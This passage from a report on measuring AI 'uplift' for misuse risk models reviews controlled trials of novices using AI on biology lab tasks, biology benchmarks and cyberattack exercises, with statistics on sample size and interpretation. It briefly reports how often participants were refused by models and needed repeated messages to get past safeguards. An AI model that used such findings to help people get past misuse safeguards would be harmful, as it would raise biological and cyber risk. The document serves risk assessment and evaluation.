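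In a small exercise, the usual warning sign is a ratio or a claim of "no significant uplift" reported without an interval. Anthropic gives a margin of 13 points for each average score in the Opus 4 comparison. If both scores were off by that much in opposite directions, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. Errors that large in both groups at once are unlikely, but the margins are wide enough that the ratio of 2.53 could easily have been above 2.8.

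A missing comparison group can be hard to notice because the write-up may still use the word "uplift". Write-ups often give phrases such as "moderate uplift" or "consistent with earlier models" instead of the result without AI. The analyst can ask an expert panel to estimate the missing baseline, but should then label the uplift parameter as partly based on expert judgment.

Testers also differ from attackers in ways that bias the estimate in both directions. A biologist with a PhD will write a better plan than most would-be attackers, with or without AI. Someone working for two days on a target that another person chose will do less than an attacker who has months. Gupta and colleagues told scorers not to penalise brief plans, because a real attacker would have more time, but each scorer then had to guess what the writer would have added.

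The write-up should state the recruitment criteria, the hours allowed and the participants' experience with AI, so that a reviewer can compare them with the specification sheet. If the sheet describes criminals who already use published hacking tools and the participants were computer science students, the developer has to explain why the students' results apply to those criminals.

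## What controlled human trials have found

A human uplift trial can directly test some kinds of success, such as whether participants' cells survived, their answers were correct or their attack reached its goal, whereas specialists who score an attack plan can only estimate whether it would work. Three studies published in 2026 tested success directly, all using AI systems from 2025. Active Site, a research nonprofit, tested novices in a biology laboratory. Scale AI, a data company, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested novices on biology problems at a computer. RAND tested people of different skill levels on cyberattack exercises. Only the computer-based biology study showed a large and statistically clear uplift.

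### Active Site's laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. About four in five were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so the group was not representative of the public. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and AI and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models before learning which group they were in.

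The participants then worked for 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August. The models ran without safety classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests.

Each task had a goal but no instructions. One goal was to keep human cells alive while moving them to fresh containers three times. Participants had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment and pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who tested the samples did not know which group had produced them. Active Site lists the success rates for the five tasks.

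| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling two specified pieces of DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring the amount of RNA in a sample | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row was the main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance. Four people in the AI group and five in the other completed all three core tasks, giving a risk ratio of 0.79 with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI access cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about 2.6. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, the ratio would have been about 1.2. The trial makes a very large uplift from these models unlikely. Most forecasters had expected a larger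 effect than it showed.

AI seemed to help most with growing cells, though the difference among all participants narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it. That difference was significant, but the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks. AI users also succeeded at this task about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts.

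### The pooled estimate and the intermediate steps

With so few people completing the core sequence, Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. The model lets a result on one task inform the estimate for another, while allowing for differences in difficulty and in participants' skill. It gives a risk ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. For a typical task of this kind that the trial did not include, the estimate is 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that AI helps at all. (The upper limit matches that of the main result by coincidence.)

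The pooled estimate uses more of the data than the main result, but the researchers added it after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis. It also describes a single task. Multiplying 1.42 across the three core tasks would give 2.9, more than twice the same model's estimate for the whole sequence.

The individual success rates also illustrate Righetti's warning about treating steps as independent. Participants could attempt the virus only after succeeding with the cells, so anyone who succeeded with both the DNA and the virus had completed the sequence. Multiplying those two rates gives about 3% for the AI group and 2% for the internet group. The actual completion rates were 5.2% and 6.6%, because the people who succeeded at one difficult task were often the same people who succeeded at the other.

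AI users generally got further even when they didn't finish. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on every step except the final one of the DNA task. Depending on the task, the probability that AI helped people progress was between 81% and 96%. The step comparisons largely involve the same people, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so they are weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would be.

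This progress matters for a risk model if an attacker would have longer than eight weeks or could get help with the last steps, but it doesn't matter much if the last steps stop nearly everyone.

Hong and colleagues left out several parts of a real attempt. The laboratory was already equipped, so participants did not have to acquire materials or set up a workspace. They did not carry the product of one task into the next, and the DNA task was easier than its real counterpart. Active Site notes that the virus is generally simpler to make than influenza. The researchers had also supplied too little DNA for participants to produce the amount of virus originally required for success. They lowered that target to a fifth of its original level after the trial, but before learning which group was which. Success rates were so low that the trial had too few participants to detect a moderate effect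 reliably.

Earlier laboratory trials were much smaller or less well documented. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a three-day trial with ten novices that found no significant difference. According to the Brazilian news report *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (Último Segundo, 2026), Anthropic tested basic biology procedures in 2024 and found no evidence that Claude improved performance.

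### Scale AI and SecureBio's computer-based study

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested two separate groups of novices. Ten people from mostly non-scientific backgrounds, such as English, film and sociology, answered written questions over two months. From one task to the next, they alternated between having AI and having only the internet. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience worked on longer coding problems. The researchers assigned each of them to one condition, usually for a single task.

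The tasks came from eight benchmarks and had time limits of 1.5 to 13 hours. Participants with AI could use several models together, including o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through the study, and only 11% of participants used it. Participants with AI scored higher on seven of the eight benchmarks, sometimes by a wide margin.

| Test | Average score with AI | Average score with internet only |
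|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | 5.1% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 10.4% |
| Coding task on dividing DNA into fragments | 77.8% | 16.7% |
| Long-Form Virology | 53.4% | 58.2% |

Overall, the researchers describe novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but they label the interval as an odds ratio, and 4.16 appears to be one too. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a risk ratio of about 3.4. An odds ratio of 4.16 would raise 5% to 18%, close to the reported figure. A risk model that multiplied its baseline by 4.16 would therefore overstate the measured effect, and the error would grow with the baseline.

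The exception in the table, Long-Form Virology, is a multi-step design problem. The researchers gave the human participants the published paper describing the key method, so the task was mostly to understand it. AI may add little once someone has found the right document. But this result is hard to interpret because the researchers accidentally left a required section out of the participants' instructions and the models refused some requests.

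AI alone often did better than novices using AI. On a test of molecular biology, models alone scored 49% and assisted novices 25%. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical research skills, the scores were 61% and 42%. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, where assisted novices scored 28% and the best model alone 21%. The researchers stopped collecting data for that benchmark early because some participants had found its questions posted in full online, so the result does not prove that people and AI work well together.

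Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert results. On the virology test, the experts scored 22% and the novices with AI scored 28%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90. The comparison shows that novices with AI and plenty of time can match experts who have much less time, which is still notable for people without expertise in the subject.

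The study's written benchmarks contain more than 200 tasks, but the same ten people provided all the answers. More questions give a better picture of how AI helped those ten, but leave uncertain how other novices would do. Because participants alternated between conditions, each served as their own comparison, so differences in ability matter less. Alternating also lets learning carry over. A participant who learned some virology from an AI would still know it when later working without the AI, which would make the measured uplift too small.

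Almost 90% of the participants who used AI gave no indication of trouble getting past the models' safeguards. That is worrying, but they were answering benchmark questions, and an attacker's requests might be easier to detect as harmful.

### RAND's cyberattack trial

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to test whether AI helps people below expert level carry out cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes a randomized trial with 157 participants that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Half had no access to AI, and the other half had access to models including o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

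Participants worked through three attack chains, each a series of challenges leading to a complete attack. The challenges involved network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. AI generally made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed a chain. Nearly everyone failed the two harder chains with or without AI, so completion rates on those chains are weak evidence about uplift, because a model could help people a great deal with the early challenges and still leave the rate near zero.

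On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues treat this as limited evidence that novices gain more. A risk model would also need each group's completion rates with and without AI, because the same percentage-point gain can correspond to very different risk ratios.

AI helped novices most on the first questions of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and suggest that AI gave people a mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. In a risk model, this could affect the number of attempts more than the chance of success. Someone who would have given up early might become a persistent attacker, even if the later steps are as hard as before.

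Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, but neither difference was statistically significant. If AI helped some slower participants finish who would otherwise have given up, their times would raise the AI group's average time, and the comparison would understate how much time AI saved.

Safeguards affected this trial much more than Active Site's. Half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those who did needed at least three follow-up messages. The result therefore measures the models together with their safeguards. A risk model that uses it should not discount for safeguards again, and an attacker with an unrestricted model could gain more than these participants did.

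### Why the computer and laboratory results differ

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap between the two biology studies. At success rates as low as those for Active Site's core sequence, the risk ratio and odds ratio are nearly equal, so its interval of 0.24 to 2.62 is roughly comparable with the computer study's 2.63 to 6.87, and the two don't quite overlap. The choice of measure doesn't explain the gap either. Active Site's largest effect on a single task, for growing cells, equals an odds ratio of about 1.8, which is still below the computer study's interval.

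**Hands-on skill.** Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to put into words, such as recognising unhealthy cells by eye. If novices fail because they lack it, written advice won't help them much. Participants in both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to see the techniques performed.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), by SecureBio staff, argues that this barrier is overrated. It estimates that someone can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that the expert judgment needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. The paper cites the thousands of students who compete each year to engineer living systems, but most of them have teachers, so the comparison slightly overstates what a lone attacker could do.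 Active Site's results support the argument better, since 55% of novices learned to grow human cells with only the internet, many more than the researchers had expected. Success rates were much lower on the DNA and virus tasks, so there may still be a serious barrier, but it need not be a lack of manual skill.

Before starting laboratory work on the DNA task, participants had to choose the correct fragments from a list and decide how to join them. AI could in principle do both from the sequences. Hong and colleagues' records suggested that 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials had asked for the right ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, so most appeared to have failed during the laboratory work.

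In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) worked with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND to re-examine the participants' notebooks and AI conversations. Many participants had requested the right fragments along with others, then used the wrong ones. Only 33 used the correct fragments on their final attempt, and four of those chose a method that could not work. Of the remaining 29, who had a chance of success, 12 (41%) succeeded. Under the original count, the success rate would have been 21%.

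If good advice had given all 60 a workable approach and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% of the internet group. The risk ratio would have been about 1.8 instead of the observed 0.85. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose a workable approach may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, it shows that a null result can come from a weakness in the model that a later version might not have.

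**Poor use of the models.** The best evidence for this explanation comes from the computer study, where assisted novices often scored lower than the AI they were using. Most of them tried to verify the AI's answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. A novice who can't tell which answer is better may replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

In the laboratory, 40% of AI users never uploaded a picture, and some barely used AI at all. But Hong and colleagues found no sign that people who used it more were better at growing cells. This is weak evidence against the explanation that participants used AI too little, because people whose cells keep dying have more reason to ask for help, which could hide any benefit of heavier use.

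The two studies also recruited different kinds of users. Some participants in the computer study had experience in evaluating language models or writing prompts, while the laboratory participants had a four-hour course. In the laboratory study, participants who used AI became less convinced over time that it was helping them, and those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The two studies measured different outcomes. The computer study scored correct answers to expert-written questions, while the laboratory trial measured whether people completed a physical product that took many steps and could be spoiled by one bad step. AI could improve most of those steps, as it seems to have done, without changing how many people finished.

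The information available to the AI also differs between benchmarks and real laboratory work. In *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduces a benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks, OpenAI points out that real work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Benchmarks built on charts and images selected for scientific papers may miss that ambiguity, so a model that does well on them can still misread a novice's blurry photograph.

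These explanations are compatible, and their importance probably varies by task. Wrong advice is the best-documented explanation for the DNA task, because Rodriguez and colleagues could trace the mistakes. Nobody has published a comparable analysis of the virus task. A future trial could separate planning from laboratory skill by giving a third group a correct written procedure. If that group also failed, better AI advice on planning would not be enough. If it succeeded far more often than the AI group, the main problem would be the models' advice or how participants used it.

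The explanation matters for a bridging argument because some of these barriers should go away sooner than others. Wrong advice can disappear with the next model, and people may learn to use AI better over a year or two. A shortage of hands-on skill would last longer, unless AI became good at teaching it through video or machines took over the work.

### How far the trials lag behind current systems

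The newest models in the Active Site and RAND trials, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from August 2025. By November 2026, OpenAI was reporting results for GPT-6 Astra. The three trials therefore tested systems that are now more than a year old, and there is good reason to think the difference matters. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found in the laboratory conversations. The newer models also handle badly written prompts much better, which would help the users who struggled in 2025. In cybersecurity, an AI system first completed a full attack on the AI Security Institute's simulated network three months after RAND's trial ended.

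No published trial appears to have compared people using a 2026 model with people without AI on laboratory work or a complete cyberattack. Anthropic's controlled exercises with its 2026 models come closest, but they scored written plans and protocols, and no comparison group had more than six people.

A recent pilot randomly assigned people to 2026 models, though for ordinary AI research rather than misuse. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each person had eight hours of active working time to make a program run faster. People with Fable 5 reached the eight-hour performance of the Opus 4.6 group after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot compared two AI systems, so this number can't serve as an uplift parameter. It does show how much a person's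 results can depend on the model version, even when both versions are newer than any model in the three misuse trials.

An analyst can still apply the 2025 results to a current system, but only with an argument for how much has changed. The success rates without AI should go out of date more slowly than the uplift estimates. Active Site's 6.6%, for example, is still a useful estimate of how often similar novices succeed with eight weeks, an equipped laboratory and the internet.

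Scheduling accounts for part of the delay. In a February post for METR (2026), one of the Active Site trial's organisers writes that four new frontier models came out during the trial. Companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, but this trial took four people more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, which the organiser compares with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. The organiser proposes running a large trial about every six months and using benchmarks for models released in between. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model to a trial would be fairly cheap. This schedule would suit a company that can tighten safeguards after a bad result, but it offers much less protection once anyone can download the model.

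## Judging whether a human trial is good enough

A developer can truthfully call a trial randomized and controlled even if half the control group used ChatGPT on their phones. A reviewer therefore has to check how the researchers allocated participants, whether the control group stayed away from AI, whether the model stayed the same throughout, whether participants knew how to use it, how closely the measured outcome matches the uplift parameter, whether the researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, and whether they recruited enough people. Sample size comes last because, if the control group used AI, adding participants only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong comparison.

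Two recent works help with these checks. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (RCT stands for randomized controlled trial), Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running human uplift studies. The interviews covered 16 studies, seven of them on worst-case misuse. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the interviews provide little information about developers' own trials. Two of the researchers also worked on the Active Site trial, a sign of how small the field is.

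*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* contains 33 guidelines drawn from medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering, which regulators and funders could use as a review checklist. Nobody has tested whether following them improves trials. The paper argues against adopting only some of them, because strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another. If that is right, a lower evidence tier should allow a different kind of evidence, not a trial that follows only some of the guidelines.

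### Allocation and dropouts

Nobody running the trial should be able to predict or influence who gets AI. Otherwise, staff could steer the keenest participants into one group. In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues had an independent statistician generate the assignment list from a public source of random numbers at times registered in advance, which left a record others could audit. Study staff had no access to the list.

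Random allocation can still produce uneven groups. In that trial, a bachelor's degree was the highest qualification for 12 of the 77 people in the AI group and three of the 76 in the internet group, although the overall difference in education was not statistically significant. The guidelines recommend measuring AI skill and subject expertise first, then randomizing separately within each level. Hong and colleagues randomized separately only within the morning and afternoon sessions.

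The main analysis should also count everyone in the group they started in. Suppose 10 of 100 people succeed in each group, but 50 people give up and leave the internet group while nobody leaves the AI group. If the researchers counted only those who stayed, the success rate would be 10% with AI and 20% without it, and AI would seem to halve people's chances. Active Site avoided this problem in its main analysis by counting the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures.

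### A control group without AI

One of the practitioners pointed out that the control group in a drug trial probably can't get the drug, whereas the control group in an uplift trial can easily cheat by using AI. Cheating usually makes uplift look smaller. If AI raises the success rate from 10% to 30% and a quarter of the control group uses it, the control group's rate becomes 15%, and the measured risk ratio falls from 3 to 2.

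Active Site blocked AI tools on the devices and the network, including the AI summaries in search results. Four of the 76 people in the internet group later reported occasional use, and excluding them did not change the conclusions. Self-reports probably miss some cheating, so Paskov and colleagues' interviewees also suggested monitoring, keeping the groups apart, and an "amnesty" after the study in which participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. A developer should report how many control participants used AI and how the researchers found out. If it can't, the reviewer should assume the true uplift may be larger than measured.

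Help from people can distort a trial too. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a ten-person pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which specialists gave brief guidance to participants who got stuck, whichever group they were in. This made sense because the aim was for everyone to get as far as possible, but it means the completion rates don't measure how novices perform alone.

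### One model and competent users

Paskov and colleagues rated nine challenges by how specific they are to language models, and only the risk that the model changes during the study received the highest rating. A practitioner working on a cybersecurity study noticed that the same model was refusing many more requests than when the team started designing the experiment. The reviewer should ask for the exact model version, its settings and safety filters, and the date of every change.

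Updating the model for all AI users at once during a trial doesn't make the comparison between groups unfair, but the result then describes a mixture of versions. Active Site added new models during its trial, so its result can't be attributed to any one of them.

Training everyone before allocation, as Active Site did, keeps the training from favouring either group. But attending a course doesn't prove competence, and the assisted novices in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* often scored below the models they were using. Researchers could check competence by giving participants a few unrelated problems that the model can solve by itself. If participants get the right answer from it only half the time, the trial is measuring uplift for people who are still learning to use AI.

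According to one practitioner, people concerned with safety often want to know how well attackers would do a few years after a model's release, when they have become much better at using AI. Researchers can't measure this directly in a trial, but they can get a closer estimate by training participants thoroughly.

### The outcome and the registered plan

The outcome a trial measures should match the step in the risk model as closely as possible, and the people who score it should not know which participants had AI. The participants will know, and their expectations may affect how hard they try. A trial also tests only some of the ways to carry out an attack, and one practitioner warned that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule out uplift on the others.

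Researchers should name one main outcome before they see results. The Los Alamos pilot shows how much the choice can matter. Its participants tried to make bacteria produce a particular protein and could repeat the three-day procedure if they failed.

| Possible outcome | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3.0 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.3 |
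| Laboratory test found the protein | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1.5 |

All three ratios come from the same ten people, which is too few to make any of them reliable. A developer who could choose among them after seeing the results could report either a threefold uplift or hardly any.

Changes of plan are not always suspicious, so a reviewer should compare the date of each change with the date when the researchers learned who was in which group. Active Site originally registered a statistical test that is unreliable when very few people succeed, and later replaced it with one that is reliable in that case. It also registered the full analysis plan after the trial had started. Both times, the researchers still didn't know which participants had AI, so they could not have been steering the result.

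### How many participants are enough

A gap between groups is statistically significant at the 5% level if one at least as large would occur less than 5% of the time when AI has no effect. The power of a trial is its chance of producing a significant result when AI has an effect of a given size.

Active Site planned for 90% power. Its pilot simulations suggested that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the three core tasks, so it needed about 75 people per group. For the internet group, the simulated success rates were close for growing cells (53% predicted, 55% observed) but far too high for assembling DNA (58.5% against 18%) and producing the virus (42% against 12%). Only 6.6% of the internet group completed all three tasks. Hong and colleagues calculated that, at that rate, the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, equivalent to a rise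 to about 12%, so almost two out of three such trials would have missed an effect of that size.

A reviewer can estimate the number of people needed in each group with a standard formula:

**n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. The value of *a* depends on the significance level, and is 1.96 for the usual 5% level in a two-sided test, which checks for harm as well as help. For 80% power, *b* is 0.84.

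For a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, the first term is 2.80², or about 7.85. The term in square brackets is 0.176, and the squared difference is 0.00436. The trial would therefore need roughly 320 people per group, more than four times as many as Active Site had.

The guidelines propose a stricter 0.5% significance level for novel claims about the effects of AI, on the grounds that false positives in a young field set bad precedents. That raises *a* to 2.81 and the required sample to roughly 540 people per group, or 1,080 in total. The table shows the results of the same formula for other success rates.

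| Success rate without AI and with AI | People per group, 5% level | People per group, 0.5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | about 2,320 | about 3,930 |
| 6.6% and 13.2% | about 320 | about 540 |
| 18.8% and 40.4% (Active Site's forecast) | about 70 | about 110 |
| 20% and 40% | about 80 | about 130 |

Detecting a doubling in the success rate takes more participants when the baseline is lower. This is a problem for misuse research because the attacks that people worry about most are usually ones that few novices could complete. The median study in Paskov and colleagues' interviews had 110 participants. With two equal groups and a baseline of 20%, a study of that size has 80% power only if AI raises the success rate to about 44%. According to the guidelines, testing whether AI helps novices more than experts takes about four times as many participants as testing whether it helps at all.

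The stricter 0.5% level makes sense for a scientific claim that AI causes uplift, but it is a poor rule for deciding whether a model is safe to release. A false alarm might delay a product or lead to unnecessary safeguards, while a missed effect could contribute to a successful attack. In Active Site's trial, the stricter level would have cut the power to detect a doubling of the odds from 36% to well under 10%. A developer shouldn't be able to dismiss evidence of uplift because its p-value (the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large) was 0.03 instead of 0.005. The guidelines themselves advise treating p-values as a graded measure of evidence rather than a pass-or-fail test.

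Statistically significant effects in small trials also tend to be overestimates. With five successes in the internet group, Active Site would have needed about 13 in the AI group, a risk ratio of about 2.6, for a significant result. If the true ratio had been 2, any significant estimate would have been too high.

Recruiting 1,080 novices for eight weeks of laboratory work is probably unrealistic. A larger pilot would give a better forecast of the baseline, so the researchers could choose a task that more people complete or allow more time. They could also make an intermediate step the main outcome, if the risk model has a parameter for that step. Or they could run several smaller trials with the same tasks and combine the results. Four trials the size of Active Site's would give nearly 320 people per group, although the combined estimate would average over several generations of models.

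### Reading a result of "no significant difference"

A trial that finds no significant difference shows that there is little or no uplift only if the 95% interval for uplift excludes larger values. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists a 2024 trial by Anthropic that found "no significant uplift" among 30 experts in three conditions. If Anthropic divided them equally, each condition had ten people. If 20% of people succeeded without AI, a comparison of two groups of that size would have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference only if AI raised the success rate to more than 70%.

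The Active Site result (a risk ratio of 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62) is more informative, but its interval still includes a doubling of the success rate. A trial ten times as large with the same success rates would have an interval of about 0.5 to 1.2. The difference would still not be statistically significant, but a doubling would be implausible.

The difference is large enough to matter in a risk model. In the first invented example, the expected harm without AI was $4 million a year. Multiplying the chance of success by 0.79 would reduce the expected harm to about $3.2 million, as if releasing the model made people safer. Using 1 instead, because the result was "not significant", would leave it at $4 million. Using the upper end of the interval would raise it to about $10.5 million, the highest figure consistent with the trial.

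The upper end is the figure to use when deciding whether the risk is low enough. Using it also gives a developer who believes its model is harmless a reason to recruit more people, because a small trial produces a high estimate. In the example, the trial ten times as large would reduce the estimate from $10.5 million to about $4.7 million. If a null result counted as no uplift, the cheapest way to pass would be to run a tiny trial that could hardly detect anything.

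This doesn't make 2.62 the best estimate of uplift. If the risk model can work with ranges, the analyst should enter the whole interval, since using the upper end of every parameter would make the total far too high. The interval covers only the uncertainty from the limited number of participants. It doesn't account for newer models, more skilled users or the parts of an attack that the trial left out. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not suitably estimate the worst-case risk from frontier models.

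A developer who wants to claim that uplift is small can use an equivalence test, which the guidelines suggest considering when researchers expect little or no effect. The researchers decide in advance how much uplift would be too much, and the claim succeeds only if the interval stays below that limit. Showing that a model is safe in this way can take more people than showing that it is dangerous. For example, if the baseline is 6.6% and AI truly makes no difference, a trial would need about 460 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a risk ratio of 2, and about 1,350 per group for the same chance of ruling out 1.5.

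### The case for description over statistical power

The Los Alamos study argues that uplift research shouldn't rely on statistical power at all. People differ so much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and success is so hard to measure, that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense" for these studies. The study recommends that researchers instead divide the task into segments, record the mistakes people make in each, and treat observations of how they use the AI as a main result. Ideally, participants could attempt each segment even if they failed the one before, so that every segment produces some evidence.

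The pilot shows why this approach is useful. During preparation, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The text-only model used in the final version avoided this, but some people found its answers so long that they slowed the work down. A success rate would not reveal either problem. Both are useful to know because a developer could increase uplift by fixing them in a new version. The researchers also suggest that refusing to give instructions for specific laboratory equipment might work as a safeguard.

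The study's argument against statistical testing is weaker. Differences between people are a reason to randomize and to recruit more participants, and a wide interval accurately shows how much those differences matter. The study also argues that regulators and developers don't currently need a single "go/no-go" answer from uplift studies. But Anthropic had already compared a trial's risk ratio with numerical limits when deciding how to release Claude Opus 4 in 2025, and a quantitative risk model needs a number even when there is no yes-or-no decision to make.

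The study offers a rule of thumb for sample size, based on how persistent the attacker is. If an attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after a failure, the AI group should have about 100 people, so that researchers can see uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. It isn't clear why the chance of giving up should equal the chance of success. Even if it does, 100 people give only a 63% chance of seeing at least one such success, and a 95% chance would take about 300 people.

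The study recommends a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, because otherwise the control group leaves little room for improvement. Such a task works well if AI makes a dramatic difference, but it can also produce too few successes in either group, as happened to Active Site. For a smaller uplift, a task that perhaps a fifth of the control group can complete is a better choice.

Descriptive studies are well suited to examining how uplift happens, including which step of an attack becomes easier with AI, where people misunderstand it, and which safeguard might stop them. They can also show what a benchmark should test. The Los Alamos researchers propose running one or more large studies to find where uplift occurs, then turning those moments into tests for new models that don't require human participants. A ten-person study can contribute to all of this, but it can't supply a risk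 ratio for the formula.

Researchers can use both approaches if they plan for both. The guidelines also call for chat logs, screen recordings and interviews alongside the main measurement. For example, the notebooks and AI conversations from Active Site's trial helped explain its null result. A reviewer who receives only observations should accept them as support for a bridging argument and ask for a numerical estimate from another source. Paskov and colleagues would add that policy decisions should rest on several studies with different designs, rather than on a single trial, even a well-run one.

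## How the choice of evidence changes the estimate

Studies with different designs usually produce different numbers, and the analyst has to turn them into one value or range for the risk model. In an invented example, attackers make 20 attempts a year and succeed in 5% of them without AI, which is one success a year. A rule requires stronger safeguards if AI would raise expected successes to at least twice the baseline, or two a year. Because the baseline is one, the expected number of successes per year with AI equals the risk ratio if AI changes only the chance of success.

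The table uses four published figures as that ratio.

| Source | What the figure describes | Ratio | Successes a year | 95% interval | At least two a year? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecasts before the laboratory trial | Completing three laboratory tasks | 2.25 (27% ÷ 12%) | 2.3 | None | Yes |
| Computer-based study | Accuracy on biology problems | 4.16 | 4.2 | 2.6 to 6.9 | Yes |
| Laboratory trial, pooled estimate | Completing one typical task | 1.42 | 1.4 | 0.7 to 2.6 | No, but the upper limit is |
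| Laboratory trial, main result | Completing three laboratory tasks | 0.79 | 0.8 | 0.2 to 2.6 | No, but the upper limit is |

The highest estimate is more than five times the lowest, although the attackers are the same. A developer who quoted the trial's best estimate, 0.79, and a critic who quoted its upper limit, 2.62, would reach opposite conclusions. The rule therefore has to specify which figure to use.

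The 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio, and treating it as one gives an estimate of 3.6 successes a year, with a range of 2.4 to 5.3. This correction doesn't change the decision here, but it would if the rule applied at four successes a year.

### Which figures are comparable

Only the forecasts and the trial's main result concern the same quantity, the share of novices who complete all three core tasks in eight weeks. The predicted 2.25 and the observed 0.79 can therefore be compared directly, though chance may account for part of the gap.

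The 0.79 estimate comes from a study of laboratory work and the 4.16 estimate from a study of work at a computer, so their average would describe neither activity. If the risk model has separate steps for planning and laboratory work, the 4.16 estimate could be used only for the planning step.

The 1.42 comes from the same participants as the 0.79, so an analyst can't count it as a second study. The choice of task and outcome also changes the estimate. Hong and colleagues registered an easier "milestone" for each task alongside full success. For measuring RNA, 18.2% of the AI group and 9.2% of the internet group reached the milestone, a ratio of 1.97. Among participants with good attendance the ratio was 2.00, which exactly meets the invented rule's threshold. For producing the virus, the milestone ratio was 0.99. An analyst who hadn't specified the outcome in advance could therefore use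 this trial to support an estimate of anything from no uplift to about a doubling.

Mixing sources within one ratio causes another problem. An analyst might reasonably replace the forecast success rate without AI (12%) with the measured rate (6.6%), but keep the forecast of 27% with AI. The ratio would then be 4.1, compared with 2.25 from the forecasts alone. The forecasters probably predicted 27% partly because they underestimated how hard the tasks were, with or without AI. Both rates should come from the same source unless the analyst can justify adjusting one of them.

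### Multiplying one ratio across several steps

Suppose the analyst divides the attack into three laboratory steps and applies the ratio for a typical task to each:

**1.42 × 1.42 × 1.42 = 2.86**

The figure of 2.86 gives 2.9 successes a year and triggers the rule. But the statistical model that produced 1.42 also gives an estimate of 1.32 for completing all three core tasks, or 1.3 successes a year. The 2.86 figure is above the upper limits of both that estimate (2.35) and the trial's main result (2.62).

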